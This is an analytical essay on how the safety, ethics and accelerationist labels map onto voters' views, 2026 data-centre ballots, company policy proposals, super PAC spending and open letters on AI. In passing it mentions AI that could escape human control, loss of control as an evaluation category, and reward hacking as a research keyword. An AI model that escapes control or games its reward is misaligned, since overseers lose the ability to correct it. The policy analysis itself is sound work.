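Social position has a similar effect. Lundgren and Tallberg compared "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with people who had none of these. The elite's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, but their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it deserves less confidence than the main results. But the people who write about AI policy mostly belong to this elite, and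 they may underestimate how much other people care about safety.

Lundgren and Tallberg also tested whether the features reinforced one another, for example whether safety became more attractive when a government would write the rules. The extra effect was about one percentage point and not statistically significant, so on average people seem to judge each feature mostly on its own. This test doesn't show whether the people who most want safety also most want government control. The comparison by perceived risk is more useful for that. People who see AI as a risk favoured safety more strongly than people who see it as an opportunity, but the two groups differed less over who should write the rules or at what level.

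People who expected AI to be unpredictable, or to affect their own lives badly, also had a stronger preference for safety. Left-right ideology was not associated with that preference. Lundgren and Tallberg had expected people on the left to be more in favor of government control, but found only a modest difference. They measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, and pooled the answers from all seven countries. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a divide between American parties over something other than economics.

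### What "safety" meant to respondents

None of the nine choices was about extinction. Lundgren and Tallberg associate their three settings with risks such as lost jobs, surveillance, bias and weaker human control over weapons. Most of these are closer to the concerns of AI ethics than to those of Yudkowsky or the Center for AI Safety. An ethics researcher who considers extinction a distraction could have picked the safety proposal every time.

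The experiment also didn't measure how fast respondents wanted AI to be developed. A respondent might want strict rules for police software and still want companies to develop medical AI as fast as possible, so her choice of safety proposals wouldn't show that she is safety-focused.

Accelerationists had no good option either, because both proposals in every pair were regulations and someone who wanted neither still had to pick one. Such people were probably a minority, since even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. The least popular of the eight possible combinations was a national rule, written by technology firms, to promote innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg consider this combination the closest match to current American policy.

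### Different routes to supporting regulation

People can also want the same law for different reasons. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. An estimated 42% saw AI developments as a risk, 37% as an opportunity and 21% as both.

Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which answers help predict which others. If older people supported regulation more, but only because they voted for different parties, the diagram would have arrows from age to voting and from voting to support for regulation, but none directly from age to support.

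One network covered people who saw AI as a risk and another covered people who saw it as an opportunity, with those who answered "both" included in each. In the risk network, support for legal requirements was directly linked to whether a person thought the European Union's planned AI rules were strict enough and to which party they intended to vote for. In this group, 95% of left-wing voters wanted legal requirements, compared with 87% of right-wing voters.

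In the opportunity network, the direct link with voting disappeared. Cremaschi and colleagues write in one passage that support in this group depended only on opinions of the EU rules, but in another that it was disconnected from the rest of the network. Either way, party mattered less to people who saw opportunities. Cremaschi and colleagues call the risk group's reasoning more ideological and the opportunity group's more technocratic.

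This contrast may be unreliable. Dividing the sample leaves fewer people in each network, so a weak link can disappear by chance. The groups also overlap, since a fifth of Germans belonged to both.

Even among people who thought the EU rules were too strict, 73% wanted legal requirements for AI. Guessing that every German favours such requirements would be wrong about 10% of the time. Knowing someone's party or general view of AI wouldn't improve the guess, so these labels would prevent none of the errors.

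In the whole-sample network, whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity explained almost none of the variation in support for legal requirements, but Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw more risk were more supportive of regulation. The difference probably comes from the answer formats. When 90% of people answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, their answers vary little, but a seven-point scale can separate mild supporters from strong ones. Worry about AI may therefore affect how strongly people want regulation more than whether they want it.

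### The votes on data centres

In 2026 many Americans voted directly on data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models, which use a great deal of electricity. On 3 November, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about them. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40. All six measures decided earlier in the year had gone the same way, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). In *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, McCauley (2026) counted 46 such results out of 47 as of 13 November.

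The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings before officials approve large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

Some outlets counted 44 or 45 measures on the same day, using *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker from the polling firm Redbud Consulting. It includes advisory questions and sorts every result into "restrict" or "allow". The sorting makes it possible to add up results, but "restrict" then covers both voters who want time to write zoning rules and voters who never want a data centre built. Hubbard, Ohio, banned all new data centres, with 77% in favour. Trenton, also in Ohio, banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. Other places adopted pauses, some as short as 180 days.

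The places that voted aren't a random sample of the country either, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where a company has proposed a data centre and residents have organised against it. But polls also show strong opposition. In an August survey by Heatmap, 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). In Ohio, which had about half of the November measures, 71% supported a temporary ban on new construction, according to a poll described in Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

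### Bills, distrust or fear of AI

Opponents of data centres might fear AI itself, higher electricity bills or the power of large companies. Each worry is a reason to want a different rule.

Someone who fears a catastrophe gains little by keeping a data centre out of her town, because a dangerous model trained in the next state could still kill her. Limiting the power each site uses wouldn't help her much either. Such a limit makes more sense for someone worried about her electricity bill. National Law Review describes these limits as the most common approach, particularly in the Midwest. Requiring voters to approve each project suits people who distrust companies and the officials who negotiate with them.

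Voters' own explanations are mostly local. Isabel Nissley's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (WVXU, 2026) describes people who already struggle with their finances and fear that electricity will cost even more. Others mentioned noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy about the projects. The leader of a group in Trenton said the result showed that people could beat "big tech". Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026) likewise lists energy bills, land use and local control, and neither article lists human extinction among voters' reasons.

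Voters' opinions of AI still seem to affect whether they oppose data centres. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Noise and water probably don't explain all of the opposition, since they should bother people who like AI as much as people who don't.

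However, voters can mean different things by "harm". NDTV Profit (2026) reports that two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to harm society more than help it. They could have been thinking of lost jobs, computer break-ins or what chatbots do to children. The influence might also go the other way, with a higher electricity bill making someone think worse of AI. Since few citizens can vote directly on any other question about AI, some may use a local ballot to express a wider worry that the ballot does little to address.

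A pollster could separate these motives by asking opponents two more questions. Would they accept the data centre if its owner supplied all its power and opponents' bills stayed the same? Would they accept it if it stored bank records instead of running AI? A person who said yes only to the first is worried about bills, and one who said yes only to the second is worried about AI. Someone who said no to both might distrust the company or not want a huge building nearby.

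Existing evidence suggests that people oppose data centres mainly because of costs and local control, and that a general unease about AI adds to the opposition. CBS News found earlier in 2026 that worries about the environment and resources contributed to scepticism, even though more people thought data centres would help local tax revenue than hurt it. The votes therefore don't show that most Americans belong to the safety camp. A resident who votes for a ban may slow AI development slightly, as some safety advocates would like, but she might change her mind if the company offered to lower her bill. Her vote also doesn't show whether she wants companies to test models before release or would restrict open-weight models.

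### Whether the parties are moving apart

In the CBS exit poll, most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, yet most people who called themselves Republicans also opposed having one nearby.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that of 100 voters, 52 choose Democrats and 48 choose Republicans, and that 45 of the Democratic voters and 29 of the Republican voters oppose a local data centre. Most Republican voters then oppose it, but Democratic voters make up 61% of all opponents. As with open-weight models in the earlier invented example, the opinion helps more in guessing the label than the other way round: knowing people's views reduces the errors in guessing their party from 48 to 36, but knowing their party doesn't improve a guess about their views. A campaign manager who said the issue helps Democrats and a pollster who called the opposition bipartisan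 could both be telling the truth.

Most Republicans who opposed data centres evidently didn't consider them a reason to change parties. Engadget reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters can name many major factors, and when the AP Voter Poll asked about 80,000 people for the country's top issue, most named the economy or the state of democracy, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

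These polls can't show whether partisan sorting is growing. To measure a trend, pollsters would have to ask similar samples the same question several times, but the seven-country experiment and the exit polls used different samples and different questions. The December 2025 finding that ideology didn't matter and the Democratic advantage in November 2026 could both reflect patterns that existed all along.

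The New Republic notes that Trump spent months urging Americans to let the industry build, so Republican voters had a reason to change their views. Most of them still opposed a local data centre, which suggests that voters hadn't divided very far along party lines on this issue by the election. Views on a national AI law could divide the parties sooner, because voters who have never seen a bill have less experience of their own to weigh against what their party tells them.

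## How the labels compare with laws, campaign money and public statements

It is easier to check whether the labels predict what companies and advocacy groups want than what voters want. Companies and advocacy groups routinely take positions on preemption laws when they publish proposals, pay for campaigns and sign open letters, but few voters have ever had to take one.

### What six organisations want

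The table covers three organisations that people usually call safety-focused: Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety, and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It also includes Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder wrote the best-known accelerationist manifesto; the AI Now Institute, which works on AI ethics; and OpenAI, which fits neither label well. "Self-improving AI" means AI that builds better AI. "Gap" marks a cell with no dated statement behind it, though the organisation may still have a view.

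| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Andreessen Horowitz | Center for AI Safety | MIRI | AI Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | only narrowly, under a strong federal law (June 2026) | yes, once a federal framework exists (June 2026) | yes, judging by its founders' donations (2026) | gap | gap | gap |
| Mandatory testing before release | yes, with a power to block (June and July 2026) | yes, without a power to block (June 2026) | gap | gap | gap | gap |
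| Limits on open-weight models | no ban, but the same tests as closed models (July 2026) | no special limits (September 2026) | no (July 2026) | gap | gap | gap |
| Chip export controls | yes (July 2026) | yes, stronger ones (June 2026) | gap | gap | gap | gap |
| Halt to self-improving AI | studying how government could slow the industry (October 2026) | no fully autonomous kind until it is safe (September 2026) | no, judging by Andreessen's manifesto (2023) | condemns Anthropic's race to build it (November 2026) | yes, by treaty (described November 2026) | gap |
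| Limits on data centres | gap | no, wants more computing built (June 2026) | gap | gap | AI chips only in declared, monitored sites (described November 2026) | gap |

Some entries rest on weaker evidence than others. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a campaign network that supports preemption. The donations are good evidence of what the two men want, but they aren't a statement by their firm. The entries for MIRI come from a hostile article in The Dossier, although they fit Yudkowsky's wish for AI development to stop.

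The table has too few answers for the error-reduction test, because 19 of its 36 cells are empty. The remaining answers suggest that the labels help most in predicting positions on preemption and self-improving AI, and very little on open-weight models and chip exports.

The safety side would accept federal preemption of state AI laws on certain conditions, though an observer would expect accelerationists to support it and safety advocates to oppose it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) accepts preemption only if the federal law is at least as strong as the toughest measures the framework proposes. Even then, the law should override states only on specific matters such as catastrophic-risk testing, and people should keep their right to sue under state law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for regulation, sets nearly the same condition in nearly the same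 words. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also makes preemption conditional, but sets a weaker condition. It proposes a federal framework built on existing state laws, after which Congress would override state rules on the same risks.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) judges the Great American AI Act to be the best federal safety framework yet proposed for the most capable models, but harmful on balance as written because it would override too many state laws. A person's label gives some idea of how strong a federal law they would demand in exchange for overriding state laws, but it doesn't show how they would vote on a bill that combines the two.

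### Tests with and without a power to block

Anthropic and OpenAI both want the government to require tests of the most capable models, and both would exempt small developers. Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to a company that trains models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what should happen when a model does badly in an evaluation. Under OpenAI's plan, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate each model before its public release and recommend safeguards. The company would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. Under Anthropic's plan, an independent evaluator would examine the company's own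 assessment of four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, a government agency could fine the company, forbid it to release further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers several versions of this power, including one that would require the agency to go to court.

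The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan, treats the power to block as the main difference between the two proposals. A survey limited to mandatory testing would not show this difference, because both companies would answer yes.

Two safety advocates can disagree about how to block a model. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, said the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, because such a large power needs protection against abuse. The blogger thezvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should take the model down first and argue in court afterwards, since some AI disasters can't be undone.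 He also objected that the draft defined a catastrophe as requiring 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which would not have covered the Hugging Face attack.

Cimino said that Anthropic would revise the preemption clause to fit its June framework better, which implies that the draft had asked for less than the published framework. The table records what organisations say in public, which can differ from what they ask for in private negotiations. But thezvi also credited Anthropic with one large improvement, giving courts the power to halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model.

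### Where the labels help less

Every recorded answer on open-weight models is some form of "no ban", so there are no differences for a label to predict. A reader of Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) would have expected disagreement, because the article described the two companies as allies against advocates of open models. It also reported the view of critics such as David Sacks that safety rules could become "regulatory capture", or rules that protect large companies from competitors.

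Two days later Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter defending open models. Its signatories included Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Microsoft, and OpenAI soon joined them, Fortune (2026) reported. On 27 July, in a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei denied that the company had ever wanted a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and asked for the same mandatory tests for open and closed models.

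The same test could still affect open models more than closed ones. Suppose an open model and a closed one can both help someone make a biological weapon. The closed model might pass the test because its developer can block suspicious requests and cut off users. The open model's developer can't rely on those safeguards, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. Amodei acknowledges that open models may be riskier for this reason, and he disputes the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He and Andreessen Horowitz both oppose a ban, but they might disagree about whether to release a particular model.

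Chip export controls don't fit the labels well either. Amodei wants to keep powerful chips from China because he fears that an authoritarian government could use superior AI to gain permanent military dominance. OpenAI wants stronger controls partly to protect America's lead in computing. An accelerationist who wanted American companies to win could support the same policy. MIRI would have the United States reach an agreement with China to monitor AI chips, according to The Dossier. Amodei's company, Anthropic, and MIRI both focus on safety, but they disagree about whether to hold China back or work with it to limit AI development everywhere.

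The labels are more useful for self-improving AI. MIRI and Andreessen are at opposite ends, much as their labels suggest. OpenAI's position is harder to place. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. He adds that it isn't happening today and that OpenAI wants to build automated researchers that work under human supervision. That work could still lead to the fully autonomous self-improvement he opposes for now.

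Companies differ more in what they say about danger than in the laws they ask for. According to a Financial Times analysis in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), five in every 1,000 words in statements by Anthropic and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. Yet both companies want mandatory tests and export controls, and neither wants a ban on open models.

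### The two campaign networks

The 2026 midterms come closest to a contest between two camps. Two networks of super PACs backed opposite approaches to regulation. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025, and its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First started months later to oppose it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections.

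| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | stronger safeguards | light regulation and preemption |
| Spending | over $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |

These figures come from NDTV Profit, which noted that two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The spending totals are rough. Public First supplied its own figure, and a tracker run by the writer Molly White counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

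Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway, so its higher success rate isn't evidence that it persuaded more voters. Sledge analysed federal records shortly before the election and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, in one of its larger general-election efforts. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

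The networks fought hardest over one Democratic congressional primary in New York. Alex Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. By Sledge's count, this race accounted for 42% of the two networks' spending on primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

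Knowing who funded a candidate doesn't always reveal the candidate's views on AI either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then backed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. The network may still gain from such donations. As NDTV Profit points out, blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one, so access to a few lawmakers can be valuable even if they disagree with a donor in public.

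A donor's views can also differ from those of the organisation he leads, so labelling the organisation by his donations can give the wrong idea of which laws it supports. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same amount again, but dropped the plan after OpenAI employees objected. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills.

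The choice between the networks was also narrower than the labels suggest. NDTV Profit describes both as "unabashed promoters of AI" that rely largely on money from the technology industry. They disagreed about regulation, but neither campaigned for the halt that MIRI wants. In *Failing the Future*, an April 2026 critique of accelerationist strategy, Leicht argues that a fight between super PACs reduces many separate issues to a choice for or against AI. Part of the reason may be that a donor can help or attack a candidate, but can't pay to support her view of preemption and oppose her view of testing. The spending would probably have split into two sides even if the donors' opinions had been more varied.

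### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the list saved on 28 July (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. The total had reached 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison described the letter.

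The letter's more than one thousand signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so their signatures don't show that accelerationists have changed sides. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi, who supports the request, likewise describes it as a way to prepare for future coordination. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because Washington had recently restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

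A person can sign such a letter and keep building AI as fast as possible without contradicting herself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the reason in its headline. Imagine two companies that rank the possible outcomes in the same way:

1. I race while my rival slows down.
2. We both slow down.
3. We both race.
4. I slow down while my rival races.

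Each company would rather race alone than have both slow down, and would rather have both race than slow down alone. Each therefore races whatever the other does, although both companies would be better off if both slowed down. An agreement would let them slow down together if each could check that the other was complying, and the signatories wanted tools for checking.

This makes it hard to infer what a company wants from how fast it moves. Without an agreement, a company that would welcome a joint slowdown and a company that only wants to win would both race. Signing the letter isn't strong evidence of which kind a company is either, because a company gives up very little by signing. Accepting inspections of its computing, once the tools existed, would be better evidence, because a company that only wanted to win would have much more to lose from them.

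The letter also makes it harder to place each company in one camp. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that it appeared days after the same companies had publicly supported openness. OpenAI signed the letter on open weights as a company, and its chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier". The two requests are compatible if open models stay well behind the most capable ones, but they would conflict if open models caught up, because a government can slow a few large laboratories far more easily than everyone who has downloaded a model.

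People who agree that AI needs pacing can also disagree about who should do it. In a September 2026 letter, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). The employees had asked the federal government to help build the tools first. Someone who distrusts the companies would have little reason to prefer the lawmakers' plan, even if she wanted AI development to slow down more than the lawmakers did.

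### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They write that it warns of self-improving AI that could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using safety as a brand while weakening its promises and lobbying for rules that benefit it.

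About 90 people had signed, and neither label covers them:

- The safety advocates include Max Tegmark, MIRI's president Nate Soares, and the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt.
- Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, signed, as did the programmer George Hotz.
- Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, is one of several signatories who work on open-source AI.
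- Émile Torres, who helped coin TESCREAL as a criticism of both safety advocates and accelerationists, is on the same list as people from both groups.

*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good. If he is right, the signatories not only criticise the same company but also agree that no company should gain great power over AI because it claims to have good intentions. Buterin made a similar complaint when he proposed d/acc.

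The signatories' agreement doesn't extend far into policy. They agree that Anthropic shouldn't have this power over AI, but not on whether anyone else should. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, Soares's institute, MIRI, would still want Anthropic's competitors to stop building advanced AI, whereas Verdon, the founder of e/acc, would presumably want them to speed up. Government control of the most advanced AI projects would also concentrate power, and Verdon argues against any such top-down control in his founding notes on e/acc. Yet MIRI's proposed treaty relies on governments to monitor chips and restrict research.

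Critics may mean different things by the accusation about lobbying. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, while Sacks and others worry about regulatory capture. Both groups could agree with a statement about "self-serving regulation", though people with the first complaint want more regulation and people with the second want less.

"Not a safe AI company" is similarly flexible, since two critics could both say it of Anthropic and disagree about every test the company should have to pass. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who is not on the list, has criticised Anthropic for focusing on future catastrophes instead of harm from today's chatbots. When the company revised its safety policy in February, she called its earlier commitments a "veneer of safety", in remarks published by the AI Now Institute. Soares, whose institute worries about extinction,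 has nearly the opposite concern.

### Whether a frontier company can be safety-focused

Anthropic justifies building the technology it warns about by arguing that someone will build powerful AI anyway. In its view, a cautious company among the leaders can study the most dangerous systems directly and set standards for others to follow. It can also help keep the United States ahead of authoritarian governments, a goal Amodei describes in the Anthropic statement as his main concern. A company that held back alone would fall behind less careful developers and barely reduce the overall risk.

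Critics reply that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments again. In this view, Anthropic helps create the race it cites as its reason for taking part.

The two sides would have to settle how much Anthropic's research and influence reduce the risk of catastrophe, and how much its presence raises that risk by making rivals hurry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk would be 10% without Anthropic and that its work removes a quarter of the risk that remains after rivals have reacted. If their hurrying raises the risk by a fifth, the final risk is 10% × 1.2 × 0.75, or 9%, and the company has made the world safer. If it raises the risk by half, the final risk is about 11%, and the company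 has made the world less safe. The break-even point is an increase of a third. Nobody has measured either effect, so an employee and a critic could both care only about preventing catastrophe and still disagree about whether to work there.

Some of the doubt comes from inside Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and signed "Pacing the Frontier", resigned in September 2026. He said both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded that the company was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment. He considered current models low risk but worried about future ones that improve themselves. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* finds the reply troubling because it came from Anthropic's own safety team.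 The reply is also consistent with what Anthropic has said since 2023, when it acknowledged that nobody knew how to make powerful systems reliably safe.

Tegmark questions Anthropic's honesty more than its strategy. He says its leaders warn in public that self-improving AI could cause human extinction within a decade, while telling investors that it is the company's "competitive advantage". Both claims could be true, since a dangerous technology can also be profitable. But the potential profit gives the company a reason to continue when, by its own warnings, it should stop. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment from The National.

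Much of this dispute depends on how much speed a safety-focused company has to give up. Anthropic supports rules that would slow every leading company, including itself, so it seems willing to move more slowly. It is less willing to fall behind its rivals, and in February it dropped its promise to pause alone. Anthropic is safety-focused if accepting any loss of speed is enough, but not if a company must be willing to lose the race. Hardly any company that stays at the frontier could meet that second standard.

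The Dossier rejects both sides of this argument. It divides "doomers" into "monopolistic" ones, who trust Anthropic to win the AI race, and "perma-moratorium" ones, who want to end it. It says both groups want a small elite to control AI and take power away from ordinary people, and that open-source AI is the best protection against them. This criticism is somewhat convincing when applied to the powers that MIRI's treaty would give governments. But the article barely considers that an elected government answers to voters in a way that a company's founders do not.

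The article's two categories also leave out many of the people involved. It claims that both factions "fiercely oppose" open-source technology, yet Amodei rejects a ban on open-weight models, and several signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement have made careers in open-source AI. Among the signatories, it names Tegmark, Hendrycks and Soares but not Wolf or Verdon, whom few would call doomers of either kind.

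## How people come to be sorted into camps

People who usually oppose one another signed the MisAnthropic Statement. Different beliefs about AI are part of what normally divides them, but people also pick up opinions from colleagues, distrust whoever their friends distrust, protect their incomes and keep quiet about unpopular views. Most research on these habits concerns American political parties, so applying it to AI involves some guesswork.

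### Separate research networks

People who work together read the same papers and get used to the same assumptions. *Polarized information ecosystems can reorganize social networks via information cascades* (Tokita, Guess and Tarnita, 2021) proposes that partisan news coverage polarises people by rearranging their social ties along political lines.

For AI, the most detailed evidence concerns safety and ethics researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, December 2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then discarded irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers left, about 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and 9% both.

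Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Their main measure, homophily, is the share of links that join two people from the same field. It was 83.1%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the fields were equally large and people chose co-authors at random.

Some of this separation comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller classify authors by the keywords in their papers, so when two people write a safety paper together, both become more likely to count as safety researchers. The 83.1% figure also doesn't show how many people work in both fields. Half of the authors in the network (51%) had papers matching keywords from both fields, but the published percentages fit together exactly if the calculation uses only two categories of author. It therefore seems to leave out the mixed authors or assign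 each of them to a side.

Another measure shows a smaller gap. It counts how many pairs of authors a chain of at most five co-authorship links connects.

| Pair of authors | Connected within five links |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |
| One of each, if labels were random | 21.5% |

Safety and ethics researchers are harder to connect to each other than chance would predict. Yet an ethics researcher is slightly easier to connect to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, so ethics researchers look more like a scattered field than a closed group.

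Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields. When they assigned the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so a few well-connected authors would dominate the routes between almost any two groups in this network.

Co-authorship can't show whether separation causes disagreement, because someone who studies bias has a good reason to write with others who study it, whatever she thinks of safety researchers. People in the same network can also disagree. Talking Points Memo describes rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists as ubiquitous both among the people developing AI and among those raising the alarm about it.

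### Cues from one's own group

People who don't have time to study a proposal often ask who supports it. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, tested whether knowing this could outweigh the proposal's content. He gave American students an invented news report about a state welfare plan. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with food stamps, full medical insurance and college tuition. The stringent version paid $250 a month for at most 18 months, with partial insurance and few other benefits.

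Some students read only about the plan. Others also learned that 95% of one party's members in the House of Representatives supported it, compared with 10% of the other's. The table shows average support, on a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), in two experiments that reversed the parties' usual sides.

| Students | Generous plan | Stringent plan |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, no party positions given | 4.75 | 3.31 |
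| Liberals, Republicans back the generous plan and Democrats the stringent one | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Conservatives, no party positions given | 3.00 | 4.71 |
| Conservatives, Republicans back the generous plan and Democrats the stringent one | 5.00 | 3.57 |

Students judged the plans by their content when they didn't see the party positions, but when they did, liberals preferred the harsh plan and conservatives the lavish one. Liberals who knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as those who knew little. Conservatives who saw the party positions reported reading just as carefully as those who didn't. Students also denied that their party had influenced them. In the first experiment, they rated the plan's details as a much bigger reason for their opinion (5.7 out of 7) than what a typical Democrat or Republican believes (3.3). Cohen concluded from a final experiment that party support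 changed what students assumed the plan would do and which moral values they connected with it.

Cohen used small samples of students chosen for their strong political views. Later research suggests that arguments have more influence than his results implied. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand used 48 persuasive messages and 24 policy issues in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). According to MIT Sloan (2023), learning their own leader's position influenced people but didn't make them ignore arguments against it. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes research in which clear information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but encouraging people to think harder had no measurable effect.

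Cues can even decide which side a party takes. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), Macy, Deri and colleagues randomly divided 4,581 Democrats and Republicans into separate "worlds" and asked them about unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers. In most worlds, participants saw which party had so far been more likely to agree with a statement, and each answer updated that information for the next person.

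In one group of participants, most Democrats agreed with the statement about robot lawyers and most Republicans disagreed, but the parties could have divided differently. In the first of two experiments, the party more favourable to a statement in one group was the less favourable party in another on 13 of the 20 issues. The first ten answers predicted the later gap between the parties (a correlation of 0.67) much better than the opinions of people who saw no cues did (0.18). In the second experiment, participants had to explain and predict the parties' positions before giving their own opinion. The issue itself then mattered more (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten answers (0.42).

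*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) is closer to AI policy. Participants read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic or Republican candidates and answered questions about regulation. In a group of 1,477 people who on average strongly preferred the Republican Party, 41% wanted an immediate halt to the development of powerful AI. But the experiment varied which party had misused AI, not which party supported a law, so it is not a replication of Cohen's test.

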